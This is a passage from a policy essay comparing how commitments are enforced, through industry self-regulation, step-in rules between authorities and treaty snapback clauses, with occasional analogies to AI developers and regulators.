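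King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They used government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of a relatively harmless one. They estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given part of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. This let them compare a small paint factory with other small paint factories rather than with a large pesticide plant.

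Companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier for their size and sector than those that stayed out, and they improved no faster. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had no positive effect on its members than that it had a negative one.

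The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but companies outside Responsible Care cut theirs at least as fast as members did. Without that comparison, the association could have presented the fall as a success for the programme.

Emissions data may understate how well Responsible Care members did. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier, and they may have improved in ways the data do not capture, such as preventing accidents. The programme might also have helped indirectly. The rest of the industry improved faster after 1990, and King and Lenox suggest this may be because Responsible Care drew critics' attention to the companies that had not joined.

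The industry later made the programme stricter. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a new security programme with third-party verification. By then the association had relied on self-assessment for more than a decade.

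### The carmakers' missed target

European carmakers made a more precise promise in 1998, when their association, ACEA, committed to reduce the average emissions of new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, according to the preamble to the regulation that followed (European Union, 2009). The target was 25% below the 1995 average of 186 grams. Japanese and Korean carmakers made the same commitment a year later, with a deadline of 2009. If the carmakers failed, the European Commission could propose a law, the kind of legislative threat that economists have modelled for pollution.

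Steady cuts of about 2.2% a year from 1995 would have met the target on time. ICCT, a research group that studies clean transport, reports annual cuts of 0.6% to 2.2% from 1998 to 2006, so the carmakers' best year only matched the average pace they needed. By 2007 new cars emitted 158 grams, according to Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. The carmakers had made about 61% of the promised reduction and would have had to cut emissions by another 11% in a single year to meet the target.

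The agreement had few parties, and outsiders could check the average, but nobody could hold any one company responsible for it. DieselNet's *EU* explains that the members of each association had to reach the target collectively. They had no binding rule for dividing the work, so a maker of heavy cars could leave it to the makers of small ones. A carmaker that did nothing would also have avoided public embarrassment, because a non-disclosure clause prevented the EU from publishing results for individual companies, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2009).

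The EU eventually carried out its threat. The Commission proposed a regulation in December 2007, and the EU adopted it in April 2009. Each manufacturer had its own target within an overall average of 130 grams. The European Parliament explains that the rules applied to 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and to all of them only from 2015. From 2019, a manufacturer would pay €95 per car for every gram over its target, according to EUbusiness. A manufacturer that sold a million cars averaging three grams over its target would owe €285 million.

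Breaking the promise did the industry little harm. It was clear by 2006 that the carmakers would miss their target, but the first legal limits did not apply until 2012. The law was also weaker than the next step envisaged in the agreement, requiring 130 grams by 2015 instead of 120 grams by 2012. A carmaker that expected a late and lenient law in 1998 had little reason to cut emissions quickly.

The evidence compares the same industry before and after the law, so other changes could explain part of the difference. ICCT credits mandatory limits with a significant effect on emissions. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the fuel-saving models of 2008 partly to the coming regulation, but also to record oil prices and new car taxes in several countries. It is clearer that a distant threat did not make carmakers keep their promise, since they missed the target,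 though we don't know what they would have done without a threat.

### A tax discount that companies can lose

In 2001 Britain introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax that added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill. Companies in certain energy-intensive industries could get an 80% discount on the levy by signing a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for their energy use or carbon emissions. According to the National Audit Office (2007), a business that missed its target would lose the discount. The fallback was a tax already in force, so the government didn't need to pass a new law and no minister had to decide to impose it.

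The share of reporting units (one or more sites belonging to the same company) that met their targets rose from 88% in the first two-year period to 99% in the third. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, explain why this is less impressive than it sounds. Industries could choose the year from which they measured progress, in some cases as early as 1990, and so take credit for savings they had already made. Officials could also relax a target afterwards if, for example, a company's output had fallen. By 2002 the industries had reported almost twice the savings they had promised for 2010.

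Missing a target also did not always trigger the penalty. A unit that missed its target kept the discount if its industry as a whole had succeeded, and about 250 units kept it this way in 2004. Others could comply by buying emission allowances, which cost less than the tax for the same amount of carbon.

Martin and colleagues then compared plants that had signed agreements with plants that paid the full tax. Large plants that used a lot of energy gained most from the discount and were more likely to sign, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. To account for this, the researchers used a rule that let a plant sign only if it produced pollutants that earlier laws already controlled. A factory making glass containers qualified but one recycling them did not, although both used a lot of energy. Eligible and ineligible plants had followed similar trends before the tax.

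Plants that paid the full tax cut their electricity use by 22.6% relative to those with a discount and a target. The study found no significant effect on jobs, revenue or plant closures. The estimated cut in total carbon emissions was smaller, at 8.4%, and too imprecise to rule out no effect. Charging everyone the full tax would probably have saved more electricity than the agreements did. The government had set the penalty in law, but it still had to negotiate the targets, which gave companies a chance to win concessions.

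Ekins and Etheridge (2006), in *The environmental and economic impacts of the UK climate change agreements*, used an economic model and reached a more favourable conclusion. They argued that the tax and agreements together saved more carbon than a tax without discounts would have, because negotiating a target made managers notice cheap ways to save energy. Martin and colleagues reply that this result depends on whether the official savings were real or came from a pessimistic forecast of what companies would have done anyway. Their own method is more convincing on this point because its baseline is the behaviour of actual plants.

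A second scheme began in 2013 and seems to have worked better. *Evaluation of the second Climate Change Agreements scheme* (2020), which the British business ministry (BEIS) commissioned, found that sites with agreements used at least 4% less electricity than similar sites that paid the full tax. But the analysis left out the roughly 15% of units that missed their targets by the most, which may overstate the savings. In a survey, 49% of the participants that had taken steps to save energy said they would have taken all the same steps without the scheme.

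Only slightly more than half of the units in this scheme met their targets without paying a "buy-out" fee or using savings carried over from earlier periods. Results were worse in the latest target period, covering 2024, for which the Environment Agency's *Climate change agreements* reports that 54.5% of the units that filed on time missed their targets. They could pay £25 for each excess tonne of carbon dioxide, and for many companies this fee has become an ordinary business expense. That is tolerable for carbon, because a tonne saved elsewhere does as much good, but a fee would be a poor way to deal with a company that skipped a safety test.

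### A private body that can expel brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers. Federal law makes it responsible for its members, and a firm generally has to belong to it to trade with the public. Expulsion from FINRA therefore ends most of a firm's business, whereas expulsion from the Frontier Model Forum would not. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can review its penalties on appeal.

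FINRA uses its powers routinely. According to its *Key Statistics*, in 2024 FINRA filed 730 disciplinary actions, expelled four firms, barred 182 people from the industry, and sent 1,369 reports of suspected market abuse to the SEC, other regulators and law enforcement. From 2020 to 2024 it expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 people. FINRA's *News Releases & Statements* includes a $20 million fine for UBS Financial over its anti-money-laundering controls and the expulsion of the firm Reid & Rudiger.

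These numbers show that FINRA is active, but not whether brokers behave better because of it. Nearly all brokers that deal with the public have to join, so there is no obvious group of non-members to compare them with. The number of cases is also ambiguous. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that disciplinary actions fell by 22% in 2025, to 431, while total sanctions rose by 77%, to $154 million, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts cases differently from FINRA. Fewer cases might mean that brokers had become more honest, but an analysis quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) describes a "significant reining-in" of enforcement.

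The same article reports that executives of small brokerages believe FINRA targets them because they lack the resources to fight back. If they are right, the threat is weakest for the largest firms. An AI regulator could be pushed toward cases against well-resourced firms instead, since it would supervise only a few developers, all with expensive lawyers.

### Which conditions mattered?

The table compares the five cases on four conditions that might explain their results. The entries on shared losses are judgements, because firms in an industry can share a bad reputation to varying degrees.

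| Case | Few members? | Does one member's failure hurt the rest? | Who checks each company? | Can someone impose a penalty without a new political decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear operators | Yes | Yes | INPO and the NRC | Yes | Much safer plants by Rees's account, but a serious failure at Peach Bottom |
| Responsible Care | No | Yes | The company itself | Only expulsion, which the association never used | No faster improvement than non-members |
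| Carmakers | Yes | Slightly | Nobody in public | No | Target missed |
| UK energy agreements | No | No | A government agency, from companies' reports | Yes | Easy targets met at first; most units missed theirs in 2024 |
| Stockbrokers | No | Slightly | FINRA | Yes | Regular penalties, with an unknown effect on conduct |

A small group of carmakers missed its target, so having few members was not enough to make self-regulation work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. This shared loss gives companies a reason to start a programme, but each one can still leave the expensive work to others. King and Lenox also observe that a trade association worried about its reputation can try to change public opinion instead of its members' conduct.

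Whether a penalty was already available separates the cases more clearly. The NRC and FINRA could act under existing law, and the British tax applied unless a company earned its discount. The EU had to pass a regulation first, which gave the carmakers extra years. King later reached a similar conclusion about self-regulation in general. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports his finding that effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, together with impartial checks on compliance.

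Even when a penalty is in place, someone must be willing to use it, and the standard must be worth enforcing. The NRC had warned Peach Bottom's managers for months before it acted. In Britain, the penalty for missing a target saved little energy when the target required almost nothing. Inspection also matters, and the best information sometimes comes from insiders, as it did from the six engineers.

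Companies might have improved anyway, and only the studies of Responsible Care and the British agreements compared participants with similar companies outside the scheme. The research on Responsible Care found no benefit from a programme without a working penalty, but it did not show that a penalty would have helped. In Britain, the clearest effect came from a tax that companies were already paying. The later scheme, which combined a target with the threat of losing a discount, reduced electricity use by a few per cent. None of the studies isolates the effect of a threat that nobody had to carry out.

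## How do states let a stronger authority act for a weaker one?

In the industry cases, regulators mostly punished companies, for example by closing a reactor or withdrawing a tax discount. Step-in rules between public authorities more often let the stronger authority take over the weaker one's work. Such rules exist for air pollution in the United States, bank supervision in Europe, ships suspected of carrying weapons, and the constitution of Cyprus. The Cyprus rule led to an invasion, and its text lacks several parts of a complete step-in rule.

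### When a state's air pollution plan fails

Under the US Clean Air Act, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on pollutants such as ozone and soot. Each state has "primary responsibility" for air quality in its territory, according to Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 7407*. It must hold public hearings and submit a plan within three years of a new limit, according to OpenJurist's *42 USC 7410*. The official text on govinfo also requires the plan to show that the state has enough staff, money and legal authority to carry it out. States can choose different methods, such as putting most of the burden on power stations or on cars.

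The process starts when the EPA formally finds that a state has submitted no plan or an incomplete one, or rejects the plan as inadequate. The state can challenge a rejection in federal court. If the plan was for an area that exceeds a national limit, two sanctions follow. After 18 months, a company that wants to build or expand a large factory there must normally arrange to remove two tons of existing pollution for every ton it adds. Six months later, the area also loses most federal highway funding. The state can avoid both sanctions by correcting its plan in time.

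The EPA must also impose a federal plan within two years of the finding, unless it has approved a corrected plan from the state by then. If the EPA made a finding on 1 January 2027, the factory sanction would begin on 1 July 2028. The highway sanction would begin on 1 January 2029, when the federal plan would also be due.

Under a federal plan, the EPA regulates polluters directly instead of giving orders to the state's officials. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot compel states to administer a federal programme, so replacing an unwilling state is legally safer than commanding it. However, states cannot count on having the full two years, because the Court held in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014) that the EPA may impose its own plan at any time after it rejects a state's, without giving the state a second chance.

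Texas lost control of some of its permits in this way and regained it almost four years later, after making the rule changes it had first refused to make. The EPA required states to cover greenhouse gases in their permits for large new industrial plants from January 2011. Texas refused to change its rules, so in December 2010 the EPA imposed a federal plan that let it issue these permits itself. Texas sued, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2013. Meanwhile, companies in Texas needed permits from two agencies. In 2013 the state's legislature decided that its own environmental agency should issue the greenhouse gas permits after all. The EPA approved the state's programme and withdrew the federal plan in November 2014.

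In January 2009 the EPA found that 37 states had not submitted complete plans to reduce haze in national parks, and it then missed its own two-year deadline to step in for many of them. Environmental groups sued, as the Act allows when the EPA neglects a mandatory duty, and obtained court-approved schedules for finishing the work. The duty to step in has some force because outsiders can ask a court to enforce it against the stronger authority.

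### When a smaller bank needs a different supervisor

In European banking, the stronger authority has more freedom to decide whether to act. *Council Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013* (2013) made the European Central Bank (ECB) responsible for supervising banks in the euro area. The ECB directly supervises the most important ones, including at least the three most significant in each country. National authorities supervise roughly 2,000 smaller banks under general instructions from the ECB.

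Article 6(5)(b), reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria, lets the ECB take over "all the relevant powers" for a smaller bank "when necessary to ensure consistent application of high supervisory standards". The national authority can request this, or the ECB can act on its own initiative after consulting that authority. The ECB can then inspect the bank's loans, require it to hold more capital, or remove its managers.

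The ECB can take over supervision of a bank even if the national authority has done nothing wrong, for example because the bank has grown or got into trouble. Under procedural rules it adopted in 2014, the ECB considers whether the authority has ignored its instructions. It also considers whether the bank is close to the size at which the ECB would supervise it anyway, and whether the bank has indirectly received money from a European rescue fund.

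The article sets no minimum period for consultation, and the ECB may act "at any time". The ECB also decides when to hand the bank back, because the 2014 rules require it to end direct supervision once it judges this no longer necessary. The main protection against misuse is legal review. A bank can ask a review board to reconsider the decision and can sue in the EU's courts.

The ECB took over supervision of PNB Banka, a Latvian bank, on 4 April 2019 after the Latvian regulator asked it to. The bank's owners had already started an arbitration case against Latvia, so the regulator may have been glad to pass the bank to a supervisor outside the country. On 15 August the ECB declared that PNB Banka was failing or likely to fail, and the bank lost its licence the following year, which left no bank to return to Latvian supervision. PNB Banka challenged the takeover, but the EU's General Court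 dismissed the case in December 2022. Since the Latvian regulator had asked for help, the case is little evidence of how the ECB would treat a national authority that wanted to keep supervising a bank.

Governments had to approve the 2013 regulation unanimously, and the euro-area members had a financial reason to do so. In June 2012 their leaders had agreed that a common rescue fund could invest directly in weak banks once an effective common supervisor existed. Countries with weak banks wanted the money, and those that would supply much of it wanted a supervisor with less reason than a national one to hide a bank's losses.

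### When a ship's flag state does not answer

On the high seas, a ship is mainly under the authority of its flag state, the country that registered it (The Maritime Executive, *U.S. Tanker Boardings Appear Consistent with International Law*). A foreign navy needs that country's permission to board, except in a few circumstances such as piracy. These exceptions do not include carrying missiles.

In December 2002, a Spanish frigate intercepted the freighter So San in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean missiles under sacks of cement (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*). The United States let the ship continue to Yemen, which had bought the missiles, because it had no clear legal authority to seize them.

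The United States then began signing boarding agreements with flag states, starting with Liberia on 11 February 2004. Under that agreement and a similar one with Panama, a request that goes unanswered for two hours counts as consent, the Arms Control Association reports. The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) allows four hours and sets out the procedure in full:

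1. American officers meet a ship in international waters that claims to be Marshallese, and have reasonable grounds to suspect it of transporting weapons of mass destruction or related materials.
2. They send the Marshall Islands' maritime authority the ship's name and position, the basis for their suspicion, and other identifying details.
3. The authority must acknowledge the request immediately, which starts the four-hour clock.
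4. If it confirms the ship's nationality, it can search the ship itself, let the Americans do so, search jointly with them, or refuse.
5. If it gives no response within the four hours, the Americans may board, inspect the ship's documents, question the people on board and search.

Suppose the Americans send a request at noon and the authority acknowledges it at 12:10 p.m. If they hear nothing more, they may board at 4:10 p.m. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots would cover about 60 nautical miles in those four hours, and a naval vessel could easily keep up. But the agreement does not specify what happens if the authority never acknowledges the request, which might well happen if its office has closed for the night.

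Silence also permits less than an explicit answer can, since it does not allow the searchers to detain the ship or its cargo. If they found weapons, they would still need the Marshall Islands' permission to hold them, and the Marshall Islands would keep the first right to prosecute.

The U.S. Department of State's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) presumes Belize's consent to a boarding only when the United States cannot reach Belizean officials. If Belize has not replied to a request within two hours, the United States must contact it again to ask why. If it cannot reach anyone, it may board, at first only to check the ship's nationality. Once satisfied that the ship is Belizean, it may question those on board and search the ship. Belize can also ask for more time or refuse the request.

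That right to refuse helps explain why small registries accepted the rule. The agreements are also reciprocal, so the Marshall Islands could ask to search an American merchant ship, though it would have to use its police force for the search.

Registries had commercial reasons to agree too. Harris (2004), in *Agreement gives U.S. Navy search rights over thousands of ships*, reports that Liberian-flagged tankers carried a third of America's imported oil, so the registry's customers needed a good reputation in American ports. The private company that runs the registry is based in the United States. Its chief executive, Yoram Cohen, told MarineLink that Liberia's ships could feel safer "under the US security umbrella". Registry representatives helped draft the agreement, and the company became the authority that answers boarding requests. Cohen was promoting his business, but his account of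 its interests is believable.

The registries may also have given up very little. David Osler of the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List told Harris that the US Navy already boarded vessels when it wanted to, and that the agreement put this "on a friendlier footing". Other experts in the same article said the Navy had to go through slow diplomatic channels. If Osler was right, Liberia could not have prevented the searches anyway, and the agreement gave it rules for them. Liberia can also leave the agreement on one year's notice, according to *"Proliferation Security Initiative" for Searching Potential WMD Vessels* (2004). It has instead extended its cooperation through a further deal that lets Liberian and American officials travel on each other's vessels for joint operations, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*.

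The best-known test of these agreements involved explicit consent. In May 2011 the destroyer USS McCampbell caught up with the M/V Light, a Belizean-flagged ship that American officials suspected of carrying North Korean missile technology to Myanmar. Belize agreed to a search, which removed the legal obstacle to boarding, but the ship's North Korean crew refused to let the Americans on. The Navy followed the ship but did not board it by force, and the ship eventually returned to North Korea.

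Boardings based on presumed consent are harder to trace, because governments often keep such operations secret. Presumed consent might also work mainly by making registries answer quickly, which would leave no boardings of this kind to count. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) notes early criticism that the effectiveness of the wider programme behind these agreements would be difficult to measure.

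### Three guarantors for Cyprus

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960. About four-fifths of its people were Greek Cypriots, and most of the others were Turkish Cypriots. The constitution divided power between the two communities. Many Greek Cypriots wanted union with Greece, while many Turkish Cypriots wanted to partition the island. The *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) prohibited both. Under it, Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the country's independence and the basic articles of its constitution.

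If the treaty is breached, Article IV requires the guarantors to first consult one another about the "representations or measures" needed. If they cannot act together, each may "take action with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty created.

On 15 July 1974, the Cypriot National Guard, under Greek officers, overthrew President Makarios with the backing of the military government in Athens. It replaced him with Nikos Sampson, a supporter of union with Greece. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London to propose joint action, but Britain declined. Turkey landed troops on 20 July, citing Article IV of the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee. Three days later the government in Athens collapsed and Sampson resigned. Peace talks followed in Geneva, but Turkey attacked again on 14 August. Its forces took control of more than a third of the island and are still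 there.

### Did Article IV allow force?

Turkey's argument relies partly on the article's structure. The guarantors discuss "representations or measures" together, while a guarantor that acts alone may take "action". Any country can make a diplomatic protest without a treaty, so the right to take action must have meant more than a right to protest. Cyprus had accepted that right when it signed the treaty. A protest would also probably not have reversed a military coup.

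The opposing argument is that the treaty never mentions force. The United Nations Charter prohibits states from using force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and it overrides treaties that conflict with it. On this reading, "action" covers only peaceful steps such as economic pressure. The Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention on the day of the landing, but later that month the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly referred to Turkey's "right of intervention" under the treaty.

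The second argument is stronger, because a right to invade another country is too important to infer from the word "action". Even on Turkey's reading, the August attack is very hard to defend. By then Sampson had gone, and the president of the Cypriot parliament had taken over as the constitution provided. Turkey seized a third of the island, which moved Cyprus towards the partition that the treaty prohibited.

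The danger in Article IV's wording was apparent before the settlement was signed. The article was the main reason Makarios was reluctant to accept the settlement, according to the Cyprus Mail column *How Cyprus paid the price of vague wording*. He had little room to refuse because the guarantees were part of the terms of independence.

### What the Cyprus treaty left out

Article IV has a trigger, but it names nobody to decide whether a breach has occurred. This omission mattered after December 1963, when fighting broke out between the communities, their shared government collapsed, and each side blamed the other. Turkey threatened to invade in June 1964, and a blunt letter from President Lyndon Johnson helped dissuade it. Turkey thus had arguable grounds for action for ten years and could choose when to use them. The omission hardly mattered in July 1974, because a coup against the president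 was plainly a breach.

A neutral decision-maker would also have been useful in 1974 because two of the three guarantors were not impartial. Greece had backed the coup, so it could not credibly help decide on a remedy, and Turkey had its own interest in the outcome. Only Britain might have organised a joint response, and once it declined, Turkey could claim that the condition for acting alone had been met. The treaty set no minimum period for consultation, and Turkey landed troops five days after the coup.

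The treaty also doesn't say who decides when an intervention should end. Its "sole aim" wording suggests that a guarantor should leave once it has restored the earlier state of affairs, but Turkey could answer any demand to withdraw by pointing out that the power-sharing constitution had not worked since 1963.

### How the four rules compare

The table uses the Marshall Islands agreement for ship boarding, because its terms are easier to summarise than those of the Belize agreement.

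| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | Notice | Permitted action | Return of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | A missing, incomplete or inadequate state plan | EPA, subject to court review | Up to two years before a federal plan, but not guaranteed | Sanctions and direct regulation of polluters | EPA approves the state's plan |
| ECB takeover | A need to keep supervision consistent and strict | ECB, subject to court review | Consultation of no fixed length, unless the national authority asks | Direct supervision of one or more banks | ECB judges that direct supervision is no longer necessary |
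| Ship boarding | Reasonable suspicion, then silence from the flag state | US officers | Four hours after acknowledgement | Boarding, questioning and searching | The flag state decides about detention and has the first right to prosecute |
| Treaty of Guarantee | A "breach" | Each guarantor for itself | Consultation of no fixed length | "Action", which the treaty does not define | No procedure |

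The ECB's trigger is at least as vague as the one in Cyprus, yet it has caused much less trouble. The main reason is probably that the action it permits is limited. If the ECB takes over supervision of a bank without good reason, the national authority loses supervision of only that bank, and judges can review the decision. In Cyprus, the permitted action was undefined. The boarding agreements define both the trigger and the action more strictly, which makes it easier for a small state to accept a much stronger partner.

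The notice periods roughly match how quickly a delay would cause harm. Polluted air does damage over years, so a state can have many months to correct its plan, whereas a suspect ship may reach another country's waters the same day. Turkey also had a reason to hurry, because Sampson's government might have become harder to remove. But a treaty can allow a fast response without allowing a permanent one, and Article IV set no time limit on the response.

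Better drafting might still not have kept Turkish troops out of Cyprus. The EPA and the ECB obey the courts that review their decisions, so a limit in the text constrains them in practice. Turkey had an army about 40 miles from the island and a strong interest in what happened there. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Turkey to pay Cyprus €90 million for the consequences of the invasion, and Turkey's foreign minister said it would not pay.

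## What if the stronger party defects or does not act?

A step-in rule depends on the stronger party both keeping the agreement and acting when someone else breaks it. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme set out in detail how sanctions on Iran would return after a breach. The United States then left the agreement, and by 2026 the remaining powers could not agree whether the sanctions were in force.

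### How the Iran agreement reversed the veto

Iran negotiated the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In return, the UN Security Council would lift its sanctions on Iran.

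The Council normally needs nine votes out of fifteen to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto them. If Iran had cheated, Russia or China could therefore have protected it. Resolution 2231, printed in United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), avoided this by changing the question put to the vote:

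1. A state in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the resolution fails, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise.

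Under this procedure, known as "snapback", a veto restores sanctions instead of blocking them. The United States, Britain and France could each restore them alone by notifying the Council and then vetoing the resolution to keep sanctions lifted. Germany has no veto, so it would have needed a permanent member to veto the resolution or seven members not to vote for it.

Under Resolution 2231, the accuser decides whether there has been a breach, as each guarantor did in Cyprus. But the resolution defines the consequence exactly and gives Iran 30 days to settle the complaint.

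Under the snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal, Iran could also notify the UN Security Council of another party's breach, but this could only restore sanctions on Iran. Its practical remedy was a clause that allowed it to stop honoring its own commitments.

### The strongest party leaves

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. The agreement contained no penalty for this. According to a Russian legal note (Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*), Iran kept its commitments for another year before it began to suspend them. Russia is Iran's partner and not neutral, but France also dates Iran's breaches from 2019. *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (United Nations, 2024) reports that by December 2024 the United States had not returned to the agreement and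 Iran had not reversed any of its steps away from its commitments.

In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback even though it had left the agreement. In a legal argument circulated by the United Nations (2020), it pointed out that Resolution 2231 lists "the United States" as a participant, and claimed that it still was one. The Council's president replied that he could not act, and thirteen members rejected the notification as invalid, according to a letter quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. The UN did not restore the sanctions. Even an automatic clause works only if other parties accept that whoever invokes it is entitled to do so.

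### France, Germany and Britain use the clause

Resolution 2231, and the snapback clause with it, was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Snapback took 30 days, so a state that wanted to use it had to notify the Council by mid-September or lose the option. France, Germany and Britain offered to extend the deadline if Iran cooperated with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and negotiated seriously. Davenport (2025) reports in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* that the talks failed and that the three countries notified the Council on 28 August.

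On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

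Russia had argued in August that the Europeans could not go to the Council until they had taken their complaint through a joint commission and then to ministers or an advisory board. It also argued that they had broken the agreement themselves, by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in October 2023, and so could not claim rights under it. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification.

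The wording favours Britain, because the resolution only "encourages" states to use the agreement's own dispute procedure first. Russia's reading would also have defeated the purpose of the clause. Polyanskiy writes that the parties could fix gaps in the dispute procedure only by consensus, so Iran or Russia could have blocked snapback by refusing to agree on how to begin. The complaint about the Europeans' own conduct is harder to dismiss, although Iran had far exceeded the agreed limits by the time they kept those sanctions in place.

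The threat of sanctions may have achieved more than the sanctions themselves. On 9 September, twelve days after the notification, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA to resume cooperation. France called Iran's steps inadequate, partly because Iran would not reveal the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025). After the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend that cooperation (Davenport, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, 2025).

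### Sanctions that two permanent members reject

Russia and China maintain that the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025. They could not veto the sanctions' return, but they can still block the decisions needed to monitor them. The Council committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the two countries opposed updates to the committee's sanctions list and rejected candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven Council members supported it, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

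The dispute has also affected unrelated work. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026) reports that disagreement over who should lead the committee contributed to an eight-month deadlock in the Council.

The restored sanctions therefore depend on each country's willingness to apply them. The EU brought back trade restrictions within days, and in November the G7 countries reaffirmed that they would implement the sanctions. On 2 December Iran told the UN that Resolution 2231 and every measure under it had expired, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*. The United States accuses Russia of violating the sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to the US government broadcaster VOA.

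The clause also has no procedure for lifting the sanctions again. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Iran could therefore return to full compliance and still remain under sanctions, which weakens its reason to comply.

Snapback's effect on Iran's nuclear programme is hard to judge because the United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites in June 2025, before the Europeans used the clause, and attacked Iran again from February 2026. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that by November 2026 inspectors had not returned to the three sites bombed in 2025. Iran blames the threat of further attacks. The sanctions did not restore inspections, but it is unclear whether inspections would have resumed without them.

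### Antigua wins but cannot make it hurt

In the dispute over American steel tariffs described earlier, the European Union could threaten enough trade to change US policy. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, also won a case against the United States at the WTO, but its victory had much less effect.

The United States had committed itself to free trade in recreational services, but it prosecuted foreign companies that offered online gambling to Americans. Antigua complained in 2003, and the WTO ruled in its favour. Antigua then asked to impose $3.4 billion a year in retaliation, while the United States put the harm at no more than $0.5 million, according to USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007). In December 2007 an arbitrator set the limit at $21 million a year.

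Antigua also had trouble finding a way to retaliate. The case concerned services, but IP-Watch's *WTO Antigua to retaliate against US by suspending IP rights protection* (2013) explains that restricting American services would have hurt Antigua itself. The arbitrator therefore allowed Antigua to suspend American intellectual property rights. For example, Antigua could have let a local website sell American films without paying the studios.

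The loss of $21 million a year would be roughly one dollar in every $700,000 of American output. A small loss can still matter if it falls on an industry with political influence. Wohl, in *The Antigua-United States*, suggests that the right to suspend intellectual property might give small countries more leverage, but he also warns that a suspension could be difficult and expensive to manage. Antigua would have had to set up the scheme, value the copied works and keep the total under the limit.

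Antigua did not ask for final authorization to retaliate until January 2013, and IP-Watch's *Bark but no bite* (2014) reports that it had still not retaliated by June 2014. In 2017, its government told the WTO that the American settlement offer was worth less than $2 million, according to IP-Watch's *US misrepresentations called Antigua online gambling case* (2017). That is less than a tenth of one year's authorized retaliation, and Antigua said it had spent more than the offer was worth on bringing the case.

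The United States tried to remove gambling from its WTO commitments by offering other concessions as compensation. It said Antigua was the only member preventing this, which Antigua denied. A powerful country that loses a case can try to change its commitment instead of complying.

The Antigua case had a neutral decision-maker, a clear ruling and an authorized penalty, but only Antigua, the injured party, could impose it. A small AI company that won a ruling against a much larger one would be in a similar position if its only remedy was to stop cooperating.

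### Canada leaves before the penalty applies

The Kyoto Protocol relied on countries to accept penalties against themselves. Canada had promised to keep its greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012 at an average of 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. Under the protocol, a country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne, have to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and lose the right to sell emission allowances to other countries.

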